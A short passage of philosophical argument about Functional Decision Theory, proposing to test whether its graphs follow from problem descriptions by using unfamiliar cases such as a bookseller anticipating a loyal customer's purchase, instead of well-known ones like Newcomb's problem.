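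Agreement on the famous cases wouldn't be strong evidence anyway, because people who know the literature would recognize Newcomb's problem without its payoffs and might remember which arrows belong in its graph. The test needs cases with no known answer. In one such case, a bookseller who has served a customer for years orders a new novel because he expects her to buy it. If FDT's graphs come from the descriptions of the problems, its supporters should be able to agree on whether his order depends on her decision function before they learn what anyone stands to gain.
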